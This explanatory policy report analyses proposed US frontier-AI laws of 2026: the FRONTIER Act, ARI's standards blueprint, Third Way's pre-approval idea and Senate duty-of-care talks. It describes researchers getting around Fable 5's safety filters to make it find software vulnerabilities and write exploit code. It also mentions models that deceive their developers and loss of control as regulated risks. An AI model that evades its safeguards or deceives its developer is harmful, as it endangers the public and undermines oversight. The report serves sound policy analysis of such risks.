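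The Under Secretary might also try to close the gap by regulation, using the minimum requirements to make every framework include a promise to carry out the IVO's recommendations. A developer that ignored them would then be violating its own framework and could face fines and an injunction. The bill doesn't forbid this, but Bullock, writing about a similar gap in the June draft, warned that courts had become skeptical of agencies that read such broad grants of power generously, and he preferred a clear enforcement clause. A company could also point out that Congress had listed the punishable failures and left this one out.

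### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The bill's benchmark is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. The natural way to apply it is to multiply the size of each possible benefit and harm by its probability and compare the totals.

All the figures in this example are invented. Each model might, within a year, help someone start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The assessor values a life at $10 million, so the epidemic counts as a loss of $1 trillion. The last column shows whether each model would be allowed under a different rule that forbids any model with more than a 0.01 percent chance of causing such an epidemic.

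| Invented model | Expected benefits | Chance of epidemic | Expected harm | Benefit-against-risk test | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | $5 billion | 1% | $10 billion | Fails | Fails |
| Office assistant with a better filter | $5 billion | 0.1% | $1 billion | Passes | Fails |
| Medical research model | $100 billion | 1% | $10 billion | Passes | Fails |

The medical model passes the bill's test even though its risk is a hundred times the fixed limit. It would still pass with a 9 percent risk, which would mean $90 billion in expected harm. The basic office assistant fails with a 1 percent risk, though it is as dangerous to the public as the medical model.

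There is a serious case for treating the two models differently. If a life is valued at $10 million, the medical model's benefits are worth as much as saving 10,000 people, against an expected 1,000 deaths. A regulator with a fixed limit would give up those benefits, or at least delay them until the developer had cut the risk a hundredfold. But the 1,000 deaths are an average of 99 years in which the model kills nobody and one in which it kills 100,000 people, many of whom might never have benefited from it. Someone who thinks a company should not impose that risk on strangers will prefer the fixed limit, even if the average benefits outweigh the average harm.

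The test also compares totals, so a model can pass without cheap precautions. Suppose a $50 million filter would cut the medical model's risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, preventing $9 billion in expected harm. A court applying a duty of care would very likely expect the company to buy the filter, but the model passes under the FRONTIER Act without it. The IVO's report covers only corrective actions "necessary to achieve acceptable levels," so it would not need to include the filter.

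The comparison is also broader for benefits than for risks. The bill doesn't define benefits, so an assessor could count medical discoveries, time saved at work and perhaps the developer's own profits. The risks are limited to dangers that meet the narrow definition of catastrophic risk, so damage spread over thousands of small frauds would not count, however large the total.

An even bigger problem is that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an epidemic. An assessor who thought it was between 0.01 percent and 20 percent could pass or fail the medical model, depending on which part of the range seemed most plausible. A fixed limit also requires an estimate of the danger, but the bill's test requires an estimate of the benefits as well, and the developer will have the most optimistic figures. The Under Secretary could limit assessors' discretion by setting minimum requirements for assessments.

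### The case for verifiers, and its critics

King thinks specialists should make such judgments. Like Anthropic in 2025, he argues that technical criteria written into law would soon become outdated. Regulation might even need to shift away from models altogether, for example toward how customers adapt them. An IVO could change its tests without waiting for Congress. He traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets," in which the government sets objectives and licensed private regulators compete over how to meet them.

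King also expects competition to improve the verifiers' work. Each very large developer would choose its own IVO, and he reasons that none would want one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might also avoid one known for being strict. Bullock raised this objection to the Illinois audits, and the FRONTIER Act addresses it with licenses and conflict-of-interest rules. However, the Act's ban on fees that depend on the result covers only the annual compliance auditor, so the Under Secretary would have to ban such fees for IVOs by regulation. IVOs would also have few very large developers to work for, and one that lost a client might lose much of its income. A later section covers how auditors in other industries have behaved when paid by the companies they check.

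No licensed IVOs exist yet. The bill gives very large developers a year to hire one, starting when the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO able to do the work. If the president signed the bill on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by June 30 and the first frameworks by January 1, 2028. If the first license were also issued that day, developers would have until January 1, 2029, to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until the middle of that year. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this market would take years to set up, while states would lose their powers immediately. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, likewise wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.

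The timetable also depends on a working office. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill establishes the Under Secretary's position in only one line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, unlike the department's other under secretaries. The June draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The FRONTIER Act authorizes no money, grants no special hiring power and never mentions CAISI. Its fees could cover only the cost of registering developers. King would keep CAISI as a source of testing methods and wants Congress to fund it heavily, but that would require separate legislation.

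Carson's other main objection was that AI companies would do the cost-benefit analysis themselves and decide whether to release a dangerous model. He is right about the release, because companies would not have to wait for the IVO. He is only partly right about the analysis. The IVO would make its own judgment of whether benefits outweigh risks at the very large developers, but nobody would be required to weigh them at smaller frontier developers.

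### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The power would cover all three tiers. Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, Section 8 would not require an incident to have happened first.

The Secretary would have to start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment and lasting no more than 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. If the company waited until the tenth day and the Secretary took the full 30 days, only five days of the order would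 remain after the decision.

To continue the restriction, the Secretary would have to issue a final order, with written facts and reasons, before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times, with a new finding on current facts each time. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them or the imminent risk had passed. A violation could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful one could lead to ten years in prison.

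Except on constitutional grounds, courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. The company could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The restriction would stay in force during the case unless the court suspended it. If the Secretary issued a provisional order by mistake and then let it lapse, the company could lose 45 days of sales without any court deciding whether the order was justified. The Secretary could not issue the same order again, because a second provisional order would require materially different facts.

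Supporters of verification worry more that the government would act too late. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for ways to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. In the invented case, the Secretary could do nothing about the weak filter on March 1 unless it met the emergency test, even if the IVO had described the problem clearly.

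How early the Secretary can suspend a model depends on a strange definition. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A weak filter creates such a chance today, so the risk is arguably "present" even if no attack is likely for years. On that reading, the Secretary could suspend a great many models. A company would object that this leaves the word "imminent" without meaning, and most judges would probably agree. Congress could avoid the dispute by specifying whether the harm must be close or only the risk.

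The Secretary's emergency power also covers more developers than the duty to warn the Secretary of an imminent danger. Only an IVO has that duty, so it applies only to dangers at very large developers. The Under Secretary would receive incident reports from other developers but would have no duty to pass them on. Even after a referral, the Secretary could decline to act.

An emergency order would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with them. It would not bind someone who had independently downloaded the weights, so it would be much weaker against a model whose weights the developer had already published.

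The section would also limit the government by making its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit is clearly a response to episodes like the use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5. A company could sue over an order that bypassed the procedure, but officials might get around the limit by giving another reason, such as ordinary concern about foreign access to sensitive technology.

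### What states would lose

The June draft would have displaced state laws on the development of any AI model. The FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws on disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and assessments of that risk, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

In those three areas, a state could not "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's S.B. 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 as the targets. The bill doesn't define "new," so California could argue that the obligations in S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, aren't new and still apply. King also describes the clause as overriding new state laws. But the word "enforce" weakens that argument, since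 a state can enforce only a law it already has. A judge might also read "new" as meaning obligations beyond the federal ones.

The clause on incidents is broader than the sponsors suggest. Its heading refers to frontier AI, but the text bars states from requiring reports of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," regardless of the model's size or any link to catastrophe. It might displace a state rule requiring the developer of a hospital's diagnostic software to report dangerous errors, which supports ARI's fear that the drafting could affect laws protecting patients and consumers. The clause also bars states from requiring reports of a "material failure of a safety mitigation," although the bill's definition of an incident leaves such failures out. If a weapons filter failed and nobody exploited it, a state could not require a report and the federal government might not receive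 one.

The preemption clause would not expressly displace state safety standards, because none of the three subjects it covers includes a direct rule on how safe a model must be. A state apparently could not require a company to publish its test results but could still ban the release of an unreasonably dangerous model, as the first version of New York's RAISE Act did. Developers would surely argue that such a ban conflicted with the federal system, and they might win on that ground.

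ARI also criticized the lack of an expiry date for the FRONTIER Act's limits on states. The June draft's limits would have ended after three years. No clause would restore the state laws if a court struck down the federal disclosure duties under the First Amendment.

### Changes from June, and the bill's progress

Several changes answer criticisms of the June draft, while others took something out.

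| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | More than $50 million in annual revenue | No revenue minimum |
| Developers that need an IVO | Annual revenue from $500 million | Very large developers only |
| Catastrophic risk | Harm could add up over many incidents | Harm must come from a single incident |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
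| Model that deceives its developer | Not listed as an incident | Listed, if catastrophic risk rises materially |
| Official in charge | Director of CAISI, with $100 million a year authorized | New Under Secretary, with no money authorized |
| Emergency orders | None | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Whistleblower protection | For reporting violations of federal law | None |
| State laws displaced | Rules on developing any AI model, for three years | Three subjects, permanently |

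The new thresholds would exempt some sizable companies from the IVO requirement. A developer with steady revenue of $1 billion a year would have needed an IVO under the draft, but its three-year total of $3 billion is below the new $5 billion threshold. It would need only the annual compliance audit, and no outsider would have to judge whether its framework was adequate.

ARI said the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public, which would include employees, report a critical safety incident in confidence. But it would not stop a company from firing an employee for making a report. State whistleblower laws would probably remain in force, since they fall outside the three subjects on which the bill displaces state law.

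The narrower preemption won over some of the draft's critics. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the June version. Public Knowledge, which had also opposed that version, now backed the bill. Bullock, who had wanted Congress to reject the draft as written, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though he thought passing it would be "a pretty heavy lift." TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, welcomed the bill's introduction but did not endorse it.

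As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action beyond the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. A later section covers the revisions Trahan proposed in November.

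## The argument for government-set standards, and how they would work

Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer could learn from its verifier that a safeguard was too weak and release the model anyway. Supporters of government-set standards want a public agency to decide how much protection is enough and to penalize companies that provide less. They would keep the disclosure duties. Their main disagreement with people who would start with disclosure is over whether binding rules can wait until more is known.

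### Why disclosure might not be enough

A company that writes its own safety rules can make them weak from the start or weaken them later. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, published by Brad Carson's group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says each of the three leading developers had "walked back or worked around its own safety commitments" within two years. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause and OpenAI's narrow reading of its framework in the Midas Project dispute both fit that account. In both cases the company decided what its own promise required, though neither case shows that a model became more dangerous.

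Competition gives companies a reason to choose weaker safety rules. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which put heavy filters around its most capable hacking model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), many users complained that the filters blocked too much. The company also began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attacks, a change that "carries real costs for us with customers." A rival with looser filters and no such policy could win some of those customers. If every large developer had to meet the same minimum, a company would lose less business by being cautious.

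Outsiders also have trouble judging what companies show them. METR's reviewers thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after they read the internal version of its risk report, which the public could not see. Even with complete access, a report that a filter withstood 40 hours of expert attack would mean little until someone decided whether 40 hours is enough.

### The letter to Senate leaders

ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations made this argument in a September 16 letter to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Senators were then discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

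The signatories' main demand was that the government, not the companies, set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards." They also asked for compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before companies release them or use them internally. They wrote that federal law should be a floor, leaving states free to add their own rules. They thought whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention, but did not make them part of the minimum.

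The signatories included the progressive groups Public Citizen and Common Cause, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that works on marriage and child-rearing. Consumer Reports signed, as did the Future of Life Institute and other groups that focus mainly on catastrophic risk. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, was one of five people who signed as individuals.

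Such a broad coalition could agree partly because the letter did not specify an agency, penalty or level of risk. The signatories could easily split over an actual bill. Public Knowledge signed the letter after backing the FRONTIER Act, while ARI had demanded major changes to that bill. The FRONTIER Act would also permanently displace state laws on disclosure and audits, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's request for a federal floor.

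### How ARI's standards would work

The most detailed design is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a legislative blueprint that ARI published in August 2026. The proposed law would cover frontier developers that spent at least $100 million training AI models in the past year. The regulator would review the computation threshold on a fixed schedule and adjust it as needed, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let an official only raise its threshold. ARI leaves open whether the regulator would be the Commerce Department or several agencies.

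Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- hacking;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation, such as large influence campaigns by foreign states;
- models acting on their own, including loss of control.

For each risk, the developer would have to describe its tests, explain why they are sufficient, and say which results would make it add safeguards and when it would notify the government. It would also have to say when it would stop developing or deploying a model. Deployment includes internal use, so a company could not avoid the rules by not releasing a model.

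The regulator would then set minimum standards for these frameworks. It would draw on developers' published commitments, technical analysis from CAISI, independent research and its own examiners' findings, but make the final decision itself. If one developer proved that a stronger safeguard worked, the regulator could require it of all developers in the next round. This might tempt a developer to hide what it can do, but a company that is ahead on safety might welcome a rule that makes its rivals catch up.

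The regulator could raise standards, but it could relax a technical requirement only if advances in safety science allowed it to do so without reducing the margin of safety. ARI says that revisions would follow a "fixed cycle" but doesn't say how long the cycle would be. With a two-year cycle, companies might spend months passing tests that no longer gave them useful information, as happened with Anthropic's tests of research automation.

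The blueprint gives no example of a standard. Suppose that in the earlier biological-weapons case, examiners found two developers whose filters had withstood two weeks of expert attack. The regulator could make two weeks the minimum for any model that tripled novices' success on the written problems. The developer whose filter failed in two days would then have to improve it before deploying the model, even if it had promised less in its own framework. The regulator would still have to justify choosing two weeks over one or four, and the blueprint gives little guidance on how to do that.

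### From government examiners to private verifiers

ARI would have the government test models and assign each developer a standing team of examiners, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. The examiners would check whether a company followed its framework and whether that framework met the federal minimum. Accredited private verifiers could later take on some compliance work, but only in risk areas where an official had certified that enough qualified verifiers existed.

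| Phase | Who checks compliance in each risk area | Who judges adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| One | The government | The government |
| Two | The government and a verifier chosen by the developer | The government |
| Three | One verifier chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government | The government |

The FRONTIER Act would let private IVOs judge adequacy. ARI also uses the term IVO, but its verifiers would never make that judgment. ARI would have the government keep doing some of the compliance examinations even in the last phase, so that its staff could recognize poor private work. ARI accepts that a good private market may never develop, in which case the system would stay in its first phase.

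The last phase would be thorough and probably expensive, because each developer would undergo ten private examinations per round, with two verifiers for each of five risk areas. If two verifiers' findings differed markedly, there would be a review, so a verifier that went easy on its client would risk being exposed by the other. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Verifiers would rotate, and they would lose legal protection against negligence claims as the government came to rely on their work.

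Developers would also file confidential quarterly reports on how far they had automated their own research, and would report any major change within four business days. ARI would base these reports on figures that an examiner can check, such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI output that a person reviews. The argument over whether Anthropic's research was moving "less than" twice as fast depended on estimates, and figures like these might have reduced it.

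### Penalties, emergencies and state law

The blueprint calls for penalties but gives no amounts, so it is unclear whether a rich developer would find it cheaper to comply or to pay. The regulator could not punish a company merely for a truthful disclosure. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

Under ARI's proposal, a senior official could respond to an emergency by halting development or deployment, ordering a particular safeguard or recalling a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. It would then stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit that ARI does not specify. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company might have to wait up to 45 days before a court could review most challenges to an order.

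ARI's blueprint also says that if people dispute whether a safeguard is adequate, the company should halt further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. This provision might matter more than the emergency power. ARI does not say who could raise a dispute or how long the halt could last. If an examiner's doubt were enough to trigger a halt, examiners would have something close to a veto, without the 72-hour limit or the need to persuade a judge.

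State laws would remain in force. A developer that complied with a federal duty would also satisfy a state duty if the federal one covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. A 72-hour federal deadline for reporting the same incidents would satisfy New York's law, for example, but a 15-day deadline would not. The blueprint does not specify who would decide which duties are equivalent, so companies could expect lawsuits over those decisions.

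### Third Way and the order against Fable 5

Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants to go further and require approval before release. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton 2026) argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that a frontier model should stay off the market if it fails a review. CAISI or licensed private verifiers could do the reviews. Defenders of critical infrastructure would get new models first, and any decision to block a model would have a time limit. The comparison with cars is weak because American carmakers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, but medicines and nuclear plants do need approval.

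Sexton's main evidence is that the government had already begun controlling releases without a law written for the purpose. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on June 9. Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from access. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality.

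OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable, stayed on the market. Sexton asks whether the administration was predisposed to punish Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that in February the company refused to loosen contract terms barring its models from being used for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models.

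The technical evidence supports Sexton's comparison. Anthropic found that GPT-5.5 and several other models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but other researchers could repeat the test. If the Amazon finding prompted the order, it is hard to see why the order covered only Anthropic's models.

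But Sexton leaves out what happened to OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Two weeks after the Fable order, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. CNN's *OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 rollout after Trump administration request* (2026) cites a source who said both the company and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer." Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports an official's claim that the administration had first tried, and failed, to get Anthropic to pause its release as well. So the administration may have treated the companies differently because OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic did not. That makes favoritism less certain, but it also means the government was restricting models by private request,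 with no published test for either company.

The administration lifted the order on June 30. Sexton complains that it never explained what had made Fable safe. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but the filter also blocked more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said CAISI had tested the safeguards and found them extremely strong. The administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, so Anthropic's statement was the public's only source for that finding.

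Supporters of standards say that in this episode the government restricted models without an agreed test, notice or a hearing. Under ARI's plan, officials would have had to go to court by the following Monday with evidence of severe harm. Even Anthropic, whose models were restricted, said the government should have "the ability to block unsafe deployments" under a transparent statute. The law that officials used was also a poor fit. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply.

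Opponents object to giving the same officials more power. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects any agency that vets models to punish companies the White House dislikes. Yet Londoño also concludes that the informal system, "a licensing system in disguise," may be worse, because a formal agency at least has to give public reasons and allow appeals. Londoño wants Congress to pass a statute limited to significant risks. Both sides therefore want Congress to limit what officials can do, but they disagree about how much power officials should keep.

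### Can anyone measure safety?

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that the government could certify a model as safe. Lyons argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties, whereas a language model can respond to a nearly infinite range of inputs in ways that its developer cannot predict, and that certification would give people "a false sense of security." Lyons would rely on lawsuits and companies' reputations instead, and points out that Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April without being ordered to.

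Anthropic's account of the Fable episode partly supports Lyons. The industry has no common way to rate a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, Anthropic wrote, and "governments have no agreed-upon standard for when to act." The company and its partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have begun drafting a standard for rating these techniques. It would score how much a technique adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things.

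A regulator could use scores like these without declaring any model safe. For example, it could require developers to fix high-scoring weaknesses within a few days and leave low-scoring ones to their discretion. Sexton accepts that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact." The objection is therefore much stronger against Third Way's yes-or-no approval than against minimum standards for tests and safeguards. Lawsuits don't avoid the problem, because a court would still have to decide what precautions were reasonable, usually after someone had been hurt. But if the government simply adopts a scoring system designed by companies, developers will again be writing their own rules.

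### Staff, speed and competition

ARI's first phase would need a large and skilled staff, which the government does not have. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, though other reports give $10 million. He wants at least $100 million a year, five times what the House Science Committee's bill would provide. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory but gives no overall cost.

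Slow reviews could also hold back useful models. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, notes that safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while developers produce new models in months. The Fable episode suggests that testing can go faster, since CAISI examined the old and new safeguards within 18 days. But that review covered one company's safeguards and had the whole administration's attention, while a permanent system would have to cover every large developer. Castro opposes pre-approval but wants Congress to give CAISI more money, so the two camps agree on funding.

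Foreign models are a harder problem. Castro expects people to download powerful models from abroad whatever the US government requires of American companies. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable. American rules could still delay the most capable models long enough for defenders to use them first, as Third Way proposes, but only while American developers stay ahead of foreign ones.

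Lyons adds that compliance costs protect large companies from new competitors, and sees Altman's 2023 request to Congress for a licensing system as a sign of this. ARI's spending threshold would exempt most start-ups from all duties, but a company that had just crossed it would face the same standards as competitors many times its size. The rule that lets the regulator make one developer's best safeguard the minimum for every covered developer could make this worse, since the richest companies can afford the most elaborate safeguards.

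### Political misuse and the courts

Written standards would make it harder to single out one company, because a regulator that enforced a rule against Anthropic would have to explain why it had not enforced it against OpenAI. But they would not make the regulator independent. ARI would allow the Commerce Department to be the regulator, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the Fable order. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the blueprint has no clause making its emergency procedure the only way to restrict a dangerous model, so an administration that disliked the 72-hour limit could perhaps go back to export controls.

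Requiring approval before release also has a constitutional problem. The First Amendment generally forbids prior restraint, which means requiring the government's permission before someone can speak or publish, and Castro compares AI models to publishing. A standard for filters is easier to defend as a rule about conduct, particularly if a company that meets it can release its model without asking. In an article posted by Encode, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology makes a practical objection to requiring approval. She argues that many of the worst risks come from companies' internal use of models, and that a barrier to release would lengthen the time when only the company has access. ARI's standards would apply during that period, but a review held only just before release would not.

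Courts would also defer less to any regulator than they once did. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges must accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. If Congress required only "adequate" safeguards and the regulator decided that this meant two weeks of attack testing, a developer could ask a judge to read the word differently. Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. A law that told the regulator to set minimum periods of attack testing for biological-weapons filters would be much less open to such a challenge. But it would not help with a danger that attack testing could not detect, and Congress would have to pass another law to address that danger.

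## The Senate talks of Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, and Cantwell's principles

In September 2026, three senators were negotiating a bill that would have put a duty of care on frontier developers, a general obligation to take reasonable precautions. The bill would not have relied on disclosure alone or on a detailed government standard. The negotiators were Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They published no text that month. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from Senate aides and lobbyists who spoke to reporters anonymously.

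### How the talks gained momentum

The senators had started work on AI legislation before the alarm of early September. Thune and Klobuchar had got an AI bill through the Commerce Committee in the previous Congress, and aides said the new one built on it, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In July, Cruz was reportedly considering the 29th for a markup, where a committee amends and votes on bills. IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* quotes him as wanting to move only legislation with "a real chance of passing into law." *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Cruz canceled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

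Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that the warning had jolted lawmakers. Gold's sources thought the three senators' bill was the only one with a chance before 2027, and said the senators might introduce it within a week. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites the same article and says Coxon's resignation largely motivated the bill. That overstates its role, because Gold described a bill already in the works, with AI companies and advocacy groups commenting on a draft. The resignation probably did more to speed up the bill than to motivate it.

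Each negotiator wanted something different. Thune said Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without hurting the country's position in the AI race. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts "to verify and test models." Cruz had tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, and the reported terms would have overridden some state laws. He needed Democratic votes to pass any bill in the Senate.

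Other members wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for certification of new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency.

### The reported terms

Nearly all the detail comes from two Reuters stories, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, September 11, 2026) and *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, September 14, 2026). The table shows who vouched for each term.

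| Reported term | Date of report | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care for AI developers | September 11 | Two Senate aides |
| Duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | September 11 | One Senate aide |
| Government power to block the release of models it considers unsafe | September 11 | A Senate aide and a person familiar with the talks |
| Override of state laws on certain AI risks | September 11 and 14 | Two Senate aides; then an aide and a lobbyist |
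| Commerce Secretary's power to request proof of reasonable steps | September 14 | A Senate aide and a lobbyist |
| Commerce Secretary's power to send government auditors to test products | September 14 | The same aide and lobbyist |

None of the three senators confirmed these terms in the statements Reuters quoted. On the record, Klobuchar demanded testing with government experts, and Cruz said he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats." The sources stressed that everything was still under negotiation.

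The two stories describe the duty a little differently, in a way that could matter in court. A company that sincerely tried but did a poor job might satisfy a duty to design a product "with the goal of" preventing catastrophe. It would not satisfy a duty to take reasonable precautions, because a judge would compare its conduct with what a careful developer would have done.

### How a duty of care differs from disclosure and from a standard

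A company can avoid penalties under a disclosure law by describing its safeguards accurately, even if they are weak, and under a detailed standard by meeting the required number. A duty of care offers no such certainty, because the company must be able to defend its choices in light of what it knew, how bad the harm could have been and what a better precaution would have cost.

American judges have been making this comparison for a long time. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand wrote it as a formula. A party is careless if

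B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. When a precaution reduces a danger without removing it, P becomes the reduction in probability.

The invented developer whose biological-weapons filter failed after two days of attack could build a stronger one. In this example, which also uses invented figures, the stronger filter would delay the new model by three months and cost the company $300 million. It would cut the chance that someone uses the model to start an epidemic from 0.1 percent to 0.01 percent. If an epidemic counts as a loss of $1 trillion, as in the earlier example, the stronger filter prevents $900 million in expected harm. This is three times its cost, so a careful developer would wait for it.

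But the company's scientists might put the chance of an epidemic at 0.02 percent, falling to 0.002 percent with the better filter. The filter's expected benefit is then $180 million, and releasing the model without it looks reasonable. The result depends heavily on whose estimate the law accepts.

A duty of care still has an advantage over rules that companies write for themselves, because a company cannot excuse a weak safeguard by showing that its rivals do no better. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after setting out without working radios that could have received weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but Hand's court held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt new equipment. By the same logic, if one AI developer showed that a filter could withstand two weeks of expert attack at modest cost, the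 others would have to consider matching it, even if no agency issued a new regulation.

The disadvantage is that companies are slow to learn what the law requires. Carmakers have a rough idea of what courts expect because people sue them after thousands of crashes. Large frontier developers are few and catastrophes are rare, so a court might not rule on whether a biological-weapons filter was adequate until after an epidemic. With a government-set minimum, even a badly chosen one, developers would know what the law requires before release.

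### Proof before anyone is hurt

The reported power to demand proof would have dealt with part of this problem. Someone who sues for negligence normally has to show an injury. Before anyone was hurt, the Commerce Secretary could have asked a developer to show that it was taking reasonable steps, and sent auditors to test the product if the answer was unconvincing. The Senate proposal would therefore have been closer to government supervision than an ordinary duty of care is.

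In the invented case, the Secretary could ask about the filter three weeks before release. The developer would hand over its test results, and auditors could repeat the attack. S.B. 53 gives California no comparable power, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would provide the tests but no safety criterion.

The Secretary would then be the first to decide what was reasonable. Rozen could not determine what would qualify, and neither Reuters story mentions fines or whether injured people could sue. If only the Secretary could enforce the duty, a Secretary with little interest in AI safety could choose not to. If victims could also sue, juries would decide some cases, and companies would have to prepare for a stricter interpretation than the government's.

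Congress could narrow the discretion without writing technical rules. The bill could list what the Secretary must consider, such as the severity of the danger, the cost of a better safeguard and the results of independent tests. It could also treat compliance with published government guidance as evidence of reasonable care, but not conclusive proof. That would give developers some certainty and still let a court penalize a company that followed outdated guidance while ignoring a danger it knew about.

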